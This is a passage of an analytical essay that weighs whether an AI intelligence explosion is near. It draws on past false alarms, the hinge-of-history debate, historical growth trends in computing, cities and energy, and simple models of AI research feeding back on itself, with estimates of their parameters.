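| 80% | 80 and 880 | 8% |
| 40% | 80 and 440 | 15% |
| 1 in 12 | 80 and about 92 | 47% |
| 2% | 80 and 22 | 78% |

Evidence that is equally common in false alarms and real ones shouldn't change our estimate of which kind we face. The excitement of prominent people is close to this, since Simon, Minsky and Good were as eminent in their day as anyone who is worried now. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, points out that Elon Musk had promised artificial general intelligence by 2025. This is a good reason to ignore Musk's latest announcement. But if Musk would announce a singularity whatever the facts were, his announcement isn't evidence that the threshold is either nearer or further away. Marcus has separate grounds for expecting no singularity this decade. By his count, current systems can do no more than two of the ten tasks in a bet he made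 about AI. That evidence is worth debating, though a system might speed up AI research without being able to do the other eight tasks.

A steeply rising graph is no better evidence than an eminent name, because an exponential curve looks steep at every date. Unprecedented developments don't set the present apart either, since earlier alarms also had them. Adams could point to radium, which had dismayed the physicists of his day, and Minsky in 1967 could point to machines that learned to play games. Even the use of computers to design better computers is decades old.

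Measurements of the loop itself are more useful, as the history of the reactor shows. Before the Chicago reactor, Fermi's group built smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a chain reaction. They used each one to estimate the average number of neutrons that each neutron would produce in the next generation in a very large pile. The estimate was below one in 1941 and slightly above one by the summer of 1942, so they knew months in advance that a big enough pile would work. Enthusiasts for atomic power in 1914 and 1933 had no way to estimate this number. AI companies now at least try to measure the comparable figure for AI, which Good could only guess at.

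A kind of evidence that was absent from all ten earlier alarms could still accompany a false one. By Laplace's rule, its estimated frequency among false alarms is 1 in 12 (the third row of the table). So a comparison with past cases can bring us to about even odds and not much further. To be more confident, we would need to understand why the evidence appears, as Fermi understood the behaviour of neutrons.

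### Is this the most influential time in history?

Some people distrust any argument that puts the decisive moment of history in their own lifetimes. The philosopher William MacAskill turned this suspicion into a calculation, first in a 2019 blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and then at greater length in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020). The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the next few centuries would be the most important there will ever be.

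MacAskill measures people's influence as the good they can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them. He defines it this way to help decide whether to spend now or save. At a return of 5 percent a year, a charitable fund would be about 17,000 times as large after 200 years, so people who care mainly about the distant future should usually save their money unless the present offers opportunities that later generations won't have. He tests the claim that we are among the most influential people, say the top million, of the astronomical number who will ever live.

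MacAskill's main argument assumes that, before looking at any evidence, we should regard ourselves as a random draw from everyone who will live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. When a randomised trial just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, its result is only about three times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not. The case for a decisive moment in AI consists of informal arguments, and MacAskill does not see how they could be millions of times stronger than such a trial.

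MacAskill also finds the claim that we live at the most important time ever "fishy". If a dealer turns over a shuffled pack and the cards come out in perfect order, we should suspect the shuffle. Likewise, we should suspect the reasoning that leads us to this claim, because we notice events around us more easily than those of other ages. MacAskill's example is Li Si, who urged the king of Qin in the third century BCE to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". The example is odd because Li Si exaggerated, but the moment was important. Qin did unify China, and the imperial system it founded lasted, with interruptions, for more than two thousand years.

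MacAskill also argues from history that later people should be able to do more good than we can, because knowledge has improved and will probably go on improving. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, had no idea how long humanity's future might be, and would have spent charitable money on aims that now seem misguided.

MacAskill grants that the present is unusual in some ways. Humanity still lives on one planet, so each person is a large part of the whole, and the economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. At 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, output would reach 10^19 times today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy. If critical inventions come during fast growth, they should come fairly soon. He takes this as a reason to look for the most influential people within the next few thousand years, but not to pick the present decades.

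In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that MacAskill is addressing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives and spreads through the galaxy. Uncertainty about survival changes the calculation. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that this century is the last and a 90 percent chance that it is the first of a million. If it is the last, it is certainly the most influential of those remaining, and otherwise the chance is one in a million. The average, weighted by the probability of each case, is just over 10 percent. Dividing one by the expected number of centuries, about 900,000, would wrongly give a chance of 1 in 900,000.

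This is correct, although nearly all of the 10 percent comes from the case in which ours is the last century. MacAskill also compares people rather than centuries, which makes the correction less dramatic. Assuming a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, Mogensen finds a prior at least ten trillion times as high as MacAskill's lowest figure, but by our arithmetic that prior is still only about 1 in 77,000.

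Mogensen's other reply is that MacAskill's two arguments undermine each other. The argument from the past implies that we are more influential than anyone who has lived before us. At least 100 billion people have lived, so by the rule of the random draw, the chance that we are among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill still accepts that we are more influential than all of them, based on a few paragraphs about science and moral progress. If informal arguments can outweigh odds that low, he cannot rule out in advance that they might outweigh other low odds.

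Treating ourselves as a random draw from all people also leaves out what we know about our place in history. In MacAskill's larger scenario, a trillion trillion people are still to come. The chance that a random member of that population is among the first 100 billion or so is about 1 in 10 trillion. Yet if that future is ahead, we are among them, and we can tell because we see that other planets are empty. Ordinary observations can therefore shift the odds by factors far larger than ten million. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a prior that gives early people a higher chance of being the most influential. MacAskill objects that this prior would have led people to expect that the most influential individuals had already lived, and that the result depends heavily on whom one counts. He prefers to treat our early position as evidence, and agrees that it should change our estimate substantially.

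MacAskill most wants to test a view he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that the first superintelligence may settle the whole future of the universe. The claim that an intelligence explosion is about to start is much weaker, since an explosion could begin in 2027, stall for lack of chips, and leave the people of 2150 with far more influence than anyone alive today. A low prior for being among the most influential people ever therefore counts heavily against the belief that our decisions will settle the whole future, but only slightly against the belief that an explosion is about to start.

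## Does the growth of order sustain itself?

If order builds up as reliably as Kelly supposes in his Technium essay, an intelligence explosion would be the latest stage of a process that has already survived wars, plagues and asteroid impacts.

### How order can grow in a universe that runs down

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy, or disorder, of an isolated system never decreases. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger explained in *What Is Life?* (1944) that living things can grow more ordered without breaking this law because they aren't isolated. They take in orderly food and give off heat and waste, which increases the disorder around them faster than their own order grows.

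The chemist Ilya Prigogine, who won a Nobel Prize in 1977, worked out a theory of such open systems. He split the change in a system's entropy into two parts:

dS = d_iS + d_eS

The change in a system's entropy, dS, is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy the system produces internally, which is never negative. The second is the entropy that flows in across its boundary, minus what flows out. If the outflow is large enough, dS is negative and the system becomes more orderly. Earth has a lot of room to become more orderly in this way, because the radiation it sends into space carries away far more entropy than sunlight brings in. It absorbs sunlight from a surface at about 5,500 degrees Celsius and radiates the same amount of energy at about minus 18, emitting roughly twenty low-energy photons for each high-energy one that arrives.

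Kelly builds on this physics. In *The Paradoxical Nature of Technology*, a post on The Technium, he defines an extropic system as one that stays out of balance without collapsing into chaos or settling into a repetitive pattern, and he thinks the imbalance keeps producing new things. His book *What Technology Wants* (2010) renames the growing order "exotropy". At a talk he gave that year, Carnegie Council's *What Technology Wants* (2010), the host quoted his description of technology as "an expression of a self-organizing universe". Another post on The Technium traces every machine back to the Big Bang.

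Each stage stores information gained in earlier ones, which makes this more than a metaphor. Genes record what worked, language lets people pass on what genes cannot hold, and printing makes so many copies that no single fire can destroy them all. Kurzweil describes the same cumulative process as a series of epochs, from atoms through DNA and brains to technology, each using the information-processing methods of the last to create the next. On this view, growth should be hard to stop, because a disaster would have to destroy the stored knowledge as well as the people using it.

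The laws of physics allow all this but do not guarantee it. Mars also absorbs sunlight and radiates heat, and it had rivers and lakes more than three billion years ago, yet nobody has found life there. Prigogine's standard example also counts against Kelly. When a thin layer of oil sits over a low flame, heat at first moves upwards without stirring the oil. Once the temperature difference passes a critical value, the oil organises itself into a regular pattern of circulating cells. If the flame goes out, the cells vanish. So order can appear at a sharp threshold, which Kelly's continuum leaves out, and it lasts only as long as the supply of energy.

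In *Extropy*, a post on The Technium, Kelly calls the rise of extropy "slow, yet irreversible," but admits that nobody has a useful measure of it for brains or books. He estimates the genetic information on Earth by multiplying some 10^30 microbes by one bit for the mutation that each generation adds, which gives about 10^29 bytes. But mutations are random copying errors, and most are useless or harmful. By this count, a burst of radiation that damaged every genome would increase the planet's order. Without a better measure, we can't tell a setback from an advance, let alone whether growth returned to its earlier trend. A review of Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* points out that he concedes his belief in built-in biological progress is unorthodox.

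### Extinctions, collapses and the histories nobody sees

Life has suffered large setbacks. The mass extinction 252 million years ago wiped out at least four fifths of marine species. Human societies have lost ground too. Around 1200 BCE the palaces of Mycenaean Greece burned, and the Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries.

Kelly can reply that these were local failures. Some species survived each extinction, and the Phoenicians went on writing and later gave the Greeks an alphabet. This seems right, and it suggests that the protection comes from having many separate copies that do not all fail together, so a process that runs in only a few places is less protected.

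Recovery can also be slow. Marine life took something like ten million years to regain its diversity. That is a quarter of one percent of the width of a chart covering four billion years, so the curve looks unbroken. A growth process could look stable on Kelly's chart and still stop for longer than our species has existed.

The historical record itself may also be misleading. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that observers can only see a past that allowed them to exist. Suppose that half of all planets like Earth suffer a certain catastrophe, and that nine in ten of those never recover enough to produce anyone who studies the past. Of 200 planets, 100 escape the catastrophe and 10 recover from it, so scientists exist on 110. Only 10 of those planets, or 9 percent, have traces of the catastrophe. Scientists who judged the risk by their own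 planet's past would therefore tend to put it far below its true value of 50 percent. The underestimate is larger for catastrophes from which fewer planets recover.

In discussing why the laws of physics suit life so well, Kurzweil mentions the argument that only a universe where people could evolve contains anyone to ask the question. The same reasoning applies to the four billion years of history that he and Kelly rely on.

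The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the effect in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). We are more likely to exist if catastrophes are rare. If we count our existence as evidence, a quiet past supports a low risk as strongly as ordinary statistics suggest. Philosophers have not settled which treatment is correct. But even if Thomas is right, Earth is a single trial, and one success is compatible with a fairly high failure rate.

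That dispute matters little for the recent history of technology, because plenty of people would have been around to notice if computing had stalled in the Great Depression. This history is therefore a fairer test of whether growth resists shocks.

### Computing through war and depression

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology followed its own S-curve, and when one reached its limits the next replaced it, so speed per dollar kept growing. By his figures, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

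Kurzweil argues that this kind of growth draws on the order already built up, in the form of better tools, and on the variety of the environment, which supplies new options. In his view, it does not run out of these resources the way rabbits run out of grass. He does accept that the capacity of matter and energy to support computation will become an issue within a couple of centuries.

Others have drawn a bolder conclusion from the same chart. A speaker at Transcendent Man, a live event with Kurzweil, said the trend had gone "through thick and thin, through war and peace". The investor Steve Jurvetson, speaking to students at Stanford, saw "absolutely no coupling to the economy" in it and said that two world wars and the Depression had had no meaningful impact (Jurvetson 2009, *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology*).

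*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) uses a much larger set of data, comparing 253 devices with a person working by hand. Before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as that person. Their productivity improved by around 3 percent a year, about as fast as the rest of the economy, and in one of the paper's statistical tests the price of computing hardly fell before 1945. The best-fitting date for the change in trend is 1944, although neighbouring years fit nearly as well. In the following decade, the price of a given amount of computing fell by about 36 percent a year.

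The First World War and the Depression are weak tests of Kurzweil's claim because there was little rapid growth yet for them to interrupt. The Second World War is a better test, and the curve changed during it, as governments paid for electronic machines to compute ballistic tables and break codes. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, puts the pre-war gains higher than Nordhaus does, at a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, but also finds that the pace quickened during the war, with a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980. That is about ten doublings in the first forty years and twenty in the next forty. An average over 1910 to 1950, like Kurzweil's, combines the slow decades with the fast one and makes the change look smoother than it was.

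Progress was also uneven after the war. By Nordhaus's estimates, prices fell by about 19 percent a year in the decade after 1975 and about 52 percent a year in the decade after 1985. He could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. Growth was robust in that it never stopped, but its rate changed several times without returning to an earlier trend, so it was not stable in the strict sense.

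In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil writes that after every recession the economy as a whole "snaps back" to where it would have been without the recession. This fits some famous cases. American income per person was back near its pre-1929 trend by the early 1940s, and West Germany and Japan recovered quickly from the destruction of the war. But American output never returned to its path from before the financial crisis of 2008. *Growth Dynamics* (2008), a study of 190 countries by Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena, found that growth usually resumed after a financial crisis but the lost output mostly stayed lost, whereas countries regained about half of the output lost in civil wars within a few years. Such lasting delays seem to be at least as common as the snap back.

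### Why Moore's law held

A trend can also look self-sustaining when people are working harder and harder to maintain it. The best-documented case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that this growth held at about 35 percent a year from the early 1970s to 2014, while the research effort behind it rose eighteenfold. They measured effort by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. By 2014, a research force of the original size would have produced growth of only about 2 percent a year.

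This conflicts with the equations Kurzweil gives for his law. Kurzweil lets W stand for knowledge about how to build computers, V for the power of a computer at a given cost, and N for the resources that people devote to computing:

V = c₁ · W and dW/dt = c₂ · N · V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂ · N · W, so knowledge grows at the rate c₁c₂ · N. With constant resources, the growth is exponential. With eighteen times the resources, the growth rate should be eighteen times as high. If we let research effort stand in for N, this prediction fails badly, because the increase in effort only just kept the growth rate steady. The equations assume that each new discovery is proportionally as easy as the last, but Bloom and colleagues' figures show that discoveries become harder.

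In Kurzweil's defence, the trend itself generated the money. As chips got cheaper, people found new uses for them, sales rose from a few billion dollars a year to more than 300 billion, and companies spent part of the revenue on making chips cheaper still. This is a feedback loop, but it depends on customers, so it is coupled to the economy after all and would weaken if people stopped finding reasons to buy many more chips.

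Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over in time to continue the trend, so that a thousand dollars would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. In that year a leading graphics card cost about 1,600 dollars and performed about 8 × 10^13 calculations per second at standard precision, or some 7 × 10^14 with the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use. Even on the second figure, a thousand dollars bought about a fiftieth of what he had forecast, a shortfall of between five and six of his yearly doublings. Computing kept improving quickly and specialised chips did extend the trend, but not at the old pace.

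### A model in which the crisis keeps coming back

Kelly thought a threshold only seems near because of how people draw charts. In a model that Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues published in 2007, a threshold repeatedly is near, and growth continues only because something new arrives in time. Their paper, *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities*, starts from the observation that larger cities produce more per person. They treated a city's output as proportional to N^β, where N is its population, and found β of about 1.12 for wages in American cities, 1.15 for output in Chinese ones and 1.27 for American patents. At β = 1.15, a city with twice as many people produces 2.22 times as much, or 11 percent more per person. Serious crime scales in almost the same way. Roads and cables have exponents below 1 because a large city can share them more efficiently.

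The model assumes that a city spends its output on two things, maintaining the people it has and adding more:

Y₀ · N^β = R · N + E · dN/dt

Here R is the yearly cost of maintaining one resident and E the cost of adding one. Rearranging gives the growth equation:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E) · N^β − (R/E) · N

If β is less than 1, maintenance eventually uses up all the output and the city stops growing. If β equals 1, growth is exponential. If β is greater than 1, there is a critical size at which output just covers maintenance. A smaller city shrinks, and a larger one grows faster and faster until the equation gives an infinite population at a finite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. A real city runs short of resources before that date, and may then stagnate or collapse.

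Bettencourt and colleagues see innovation as the escape. Steam power, cars or digital networks change the constants in the equation and start a new curve that reaches infinity at a later date. But larger cities have less time before that date, because well above the critical size the time left is proportional to N^(1−β). With β = 1.15, each doubling of the population multiplies the time left by 2^(−0.15), or about 0.90, so after ten doublings only 35 percent remains.

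An innovation must change the equation's constants to delay the singularity. If a city starts again at its present size with the old constants, the equation gives the same date. Even successful innovations can postpone that date for only a limited time. Suppose the first interval lasts 50 years, the city doubles between innovations, and each interval is 10 percent shorter than the last. The intervals are 50, 45, 41 years and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to only about 500 years. Long before that, innovations would have to come faster than anyone could build them. In *Scale* (2017), West compares the process to jumping from one accelerating treadmill to another, ever more often.

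If something like this is true, surviving a series of alarms would not show that they were false, because each crisis would have been real and an innovation would have averted it. The model is also in some tension with Bloom and colleagues' results. It requires innovations at an increasing rate, while they find that each one takes more research than the last, so research effort would have to grow for both reasons.

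The evidence for the model is weaker than the mathematics. Bettencourt and colleagues point to New York, whose population has grown since 1790 in faster-than-exponential bursts separated by short slowdowns. But within its official boundaries the city grew only from 7.9 million people in 1950 to 8.8 million in 2020, which does not look like growth toward infinity. Cities grow mainly because people move there or have children, and as the world's population showed, greater wealth need not increase either.

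The exponents are also in dispute. In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011), Cosma Shalizi reanalysed the American data and found that cities of the same size differ so much in output per person that a logarithm fits about as well as a power of N. This variation is hard to see in total output, which rises with population whatever happens per head. The choice of curve determines whether there is a singularity. If output per head rises with the logarithm of population, the growth term becomes N · ln N, and the solution is a double exponential, which never reaches infinity. Kurzweil's appendix uses an equation of this kind to avoid infinite knowledge.

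In *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws* (2015), Elsa Arcaute and colleagues found that in England and Wales the exponent for many quantities depends on where one draws the city's edge, and that some of the supposed advantages of size disappear. Comparing cities at one date also may not show how a single city changes as it grows. London may be richer per head than Leeds because it is the capital, in which case Leeds would not catch up by doubling its population. The model is therefore best read as showing that a recurring near-crisis is possible, and that a smooth record of growth could conceal one.

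### Growth that runs out of atoms

Growth cannot continue at its present rate for very long by historical standards, whatever sustains it. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the same point as MacAskill, but with a nearer date. After another 8,200 years of growth at 2 percent a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Karnofsky puts the number of atoms in the galaxy at less than 10^70, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

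Economic value can grow without using more matter. A better film uses no more atoms than a worse one, and people might come to value things we cannot imagine. But it is hard to believe that they could value what they get from one atom more than everything humanity now produces, and then value it twice as much 35 years later.

Expansion into space doesn't help for long either. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of the time since it set out, which is a rate of 3/t a year after t years. After 150 years the reachable volume is growing by 2 percent a year, and after 1,500 years by 0.2 percent. In 8,200 years people could not cross the galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years wide. An economy that depended on matter would have to slow down well before Karnofsky's date.

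Someone who expects steady growth for another century can accept all of this. Karnofsky concludes that growth at the present rate is a brief episode, a few centuries old and with at most some thousands of years to go. It could end in stagnation, collapse or much faster growth, and the arithmetic gives no reason to expect one over the others. The arithmetic does limit Kelly's claim that the Singularity is always near, though perhaps not within the span of his own example, a chart from the year 3006. By then, growth of 2 percent a year would have made the economy about 270 million times as large as it is now. The number of atoms alone would not rule that out, but heat might.

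### Industrial growth as a terminal phase

The economist Wim Naudé is much more pessimistic than Karnofsky. In the 2026 paper that dates the industrial revolution to about 1700, he compares industrial growth to cancer. A cell usually needs several mutations before it turns malignant, and then it multiplies until the tumour reaches a "lethal burden", about a kilogram in a human patient. On his account, society passed through a similar series of unlikely steps, and the world economy has since doubled roughly every 38 years and will keep growing until it destroys what it depends on.

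The statistics behind the analogy are doubtful. In the cancer model, risk rises as a power of age, and the exponent reflects the number of mutations. By analogy, six steps should give world output before 1700 an exponent of about 6. When Naudé fitted the existing estimates, he got 0.6. He then kept the six steps and calculated the output they would require. This reconstruction cannot support the theory, because he assumed the theory in making it. The cancer curve also describes how often a disease appears among many people, whereas there has been only one industrial revolution.

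Population growth is a good counterexample to the idea that runaway growth must kill its host. It accelerated for centuries, then slowed because families decided to have fewer children, a choice tumour cells cannot make.

Naudé's argument from heat, which he takes from the physicist Tom Murphy, is stronger. All the energy people use ends up as waste heat, however clean its source. Humanity uses about 18 terawatts (trillion watts), and Earth absorbs about 121,500 from the Sun. If energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, it will exceed the absorbed sunlight in about 400 years. A planet must radiate away all the heat it receives, and the radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Naudé uses this relationship to calculate that, at the same growth rate, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in 414 years. In his conclusion, he gives about the same figure for growth of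 1.8 percent, but his formula yields more than 500 years at that rate.

The usual reply is that an economy can grow without using more energy, as several rich countries have done for decades. Naudé answers that efficiency gains have a limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing one bit of information, so a computer that performs ever more operations must eventually use more energy, however well it is designed. But this minimum is far below what present machines use, and it applies only to erasing information, which some proposed designs would largely avoid. Heat is therefore a firm limit on growth in energy use but a much looser one on growth in knowledge or computation. The limit implies that energy growth will stop, but it doesn't imply that civilisation will collapse when that happens.

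Naudé's other estimates come from treating us as a random draw from all the people who will ever live. About 117 billion people have been born so far. If we are as likely to be in the first half as in the second, there is an even chance that at most another 117 billion will follow, which would take 873 years at 134 million births a year. This figure depends heavily on birth rates. If world population fell to 2.9 billion by 2200 and stayed there, the same number of births would take about 3,500 years. Applied to industrial civilisation, the method gives a 95 percent chance that it will last between 8 and about 12,700 more years, a range too wide to be of much use for planning. Naudé also cites the physicist Ken Olum's objection that a person is more likely to exist at all if the species is long-lived, which favours a longer future.

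Naudé's most relevant calculation assumes that a superintelligence raises economic growth to 35 percent a year. If energy use grows nine tenths as fast, the oceans boil about 30 years later. (The abstract gives 26 years because the final step of the calculation divides by 35 percent instead of 31.5.) Waste heat would cause serious trouble much sooner. By his figures, it now warms the planet about a thirtieth as much as carbon dioxide from human activity does, and at this rate of growth it would match that effect after about 11 years. So a physical limit that is centuries away at ordinary growth rates could arrive within about a decade of an economic explosion on Earth, unless most of the growth came from better software that used no more energy.

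## When does AI research by AI speed itself up, and when does it fade?

These physical limits matter only if an explosion starts. Once AI systems do the research that improves AI, each improvement adds to the workforce looking for the next one, but the next one is also harder to find. A two-equation model shows when the growth in the workforce outweighs the growth in difficulty.

### A model with two equations

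Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given stock of chips can do with it, and let E be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought assume that every doubling of E doubles S a fixed number of times, r:

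S = E^r

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many of them can run, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S:

dE/dt = c · S

For S to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling starts with E higher by that factor than at the start of the one before, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work. Twice as many AI researchers are there to do it, so it takes

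2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time and growth is exponential. If r is 1.4, each doubling takes 1.64 times as much work as the one before but 0.82 times as long, so infinitely many doublings take 1 / (1 − 0.82), or about 5.6, times as long as the first. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much work as the one before and 1.35 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

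| Growth in software efficiency | Time if r = 0.7 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 32 times | 10 months | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| 1,024 times | 4.5 years | 10 months | 4.8 months |
| About a million times | 91 years | 20 months | 5.5 months |

Ideas get harder to find in every column, including the explosive one. Combining the two equations makes dS/dt proportional to S^(2 − 1/r). As before, this growth law gives a hyperbola when its exponent is above 1, which happens exactly when r is above 1.

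The model depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that AI does all the research, so no step waits for people, and that a million systems working side by side achieve as much as one working a million times as long. It also assumes that new software improves the AI workforce immediately and that the stock of chips is fixed, although in reality companies keep buying more.

Finally, r has to stay constant, which it cannot do forever. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) guesses that software could become about 10^12 times as efficient before it reaches physical limits, which allows about forty doublings. If r stayed at 1.4 and the first doubling took a month, the fortieth would take about 19 minutes. Training a leading model takes about three months, so the equations must fail long before the fortieth doubling.

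### The comparison with a chain reaction

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI progress to nuclear fission in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adding a little more uranium to a pile smoothly raises the multiplication factor (the average number of neutrons each neutron produces, which Fermi's group estimated) from just below one to just above it. The individual fissions don't change, but the number of neutrons now grows instead of shrinking. At a factor of 0.99, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about 370 after 100 generations and to none after 1,000. At 1.01, they grow to about 2,700 after 100 generations and 21 million after 1,000.

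The value of r also determines which of two opposite outcomes occurs, and it too can change smoothly. Progress may therefore not stay steady even if a graph of AI ability has been steady so far. But the comparison does not hold in several respects.

Below the threshold, AI research slows down but the improvements already made remain, unlike a chain reaction, which dies out. Even with r at 0.7, software in the table becomes 32 times as efficient in ten months. Eth and Davidson estimate that this gain, made once AI can do all of its own research, would roughly match the recent yearly gain from better software and more hardware combined.

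Above the threshold, the number of neutrons has a constant doubling time, while in the model of AI research the doubling time shrinks. Each fission leaves the next about as easy until the fuel heats up or runs down, but a discovery can make the next one harder. AI research could therefore use up its best ideas, and r could fall back below 1.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite human evolution. Human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees and are only three or four times as large, but humans have been to the moon. This suggests a different kind of threshold, a level of ability at which new achievements become possible. The comparison does not show that AI research would keep speeding itself up once AI reached that level. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody knows how far AI is from any such threshold.

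### Why the curve need not reach infinity

The time from one neutron to the next is called the generation time. Fewer than one neutron in a hundred emerges seconds late, but close to the threshold these late neutrons slow the reaction enough for reactor operators to control it.

Toby Ord applies the idea to AI in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where the generation time is how long AI takes to get from one improvement to the next. If each round takes at least a week, only about fifty fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount to AI ability, so ability cannot become infinite on any date. For that to happen, the rounds would have to shorten towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

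Growth could still be faster than exponential if, for example, one round doubled the efficiency of AI, the next multiplied it by four, and the next by sixteen. Ord thinks progress could plausibly follow another course, accelerating while AI shortens the rounds, then growing exponentially at a fast rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally levelling off.

Delays therefore remove the infinite value but don't move the threshold. Each round of equal length brings a larger percentage gain than the last if r is above 1, and a smaller one if r is below 1. Companies could also use some of their gains to shorten the rounds. In Eth and Davidson's example, a thirtyfold improvement in training efficiency lets a company train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

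### Estimates of r

Forecasters can estimate r from past human research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. If efficiency doubles every 9 months and cumulative effort doubles every 12.5 months, r is about 1.4.

Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, applied a more elaborate version of this method to image recognition, using the number of researchers as a proxy for effort. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

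Eth and Davidson raised these figures to a best guess of 1 to 4. The estimates from AI mostly cover gains in training efficiency. They leave out new abilities, as well as techniques that add to those gains, such as better prompting. Eth and Davidson count a new ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's research output as doubling the software's efficiency would. They think correcting for each omission might double r, but both corrections are judgements rather than measurements.

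They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more chips every year during the period Epoch's data covers. If the extra chips contributed to the progress, researchers with a fixed number would have made less. A later Forethought estimate, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at the top it takes about 40 percent less time. Forethought estimates about a 50 percent chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself.

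Much of this uncertainty is about experiments. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of its model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. On the other hand, each increase in scale may have made new discoveries easy to find, and these easy discoveries would run out if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

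Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example. They suppose that an AI system's capability is

C = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of its algorithms and T the computing power used to train it. Better algorithms help until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until the company gets more chips, however many brilliant AI researchers it runs.

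*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, examines how easily additional thinking can replace missing experiments. Replacement is easy in their basic model, but not in a second model where useful experiments must grow with the size of the newest AI models. Whitfill and Wu treat easy replacement as necessary for an explosion, so if the second model is right, a high r would not be enough.

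### How strong is the loop now?

These estimates of r apply to research that AI has taken over completely. A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR also estimate how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. They conclude that it is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

Their condition multiplies the return to research, which is equivalent to r, by the effect of better software on AI ability and the effect of AI ability on research effort. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product is above 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs, such as staff and chips, both triple every year, which gives a return to research of 1.

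"Is the Singularity Always Near?" measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI software raises the score by about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, so each point must add about 15 percent.

To estimate how much each point adds in practice, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers report that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. By our arithmetic,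 the estimates compare as follows.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 ECI points | Extra research effort from doubling software efficiency | How much stronger the loop would need to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (low end of METR's survey) | 10% | 7 times |
| 2 times (high end of METR's survey) | 22% | 3.6 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's engineers) | 48% | 1.8 times |
| Nearly 12 times (the threshold) | 100% | – |

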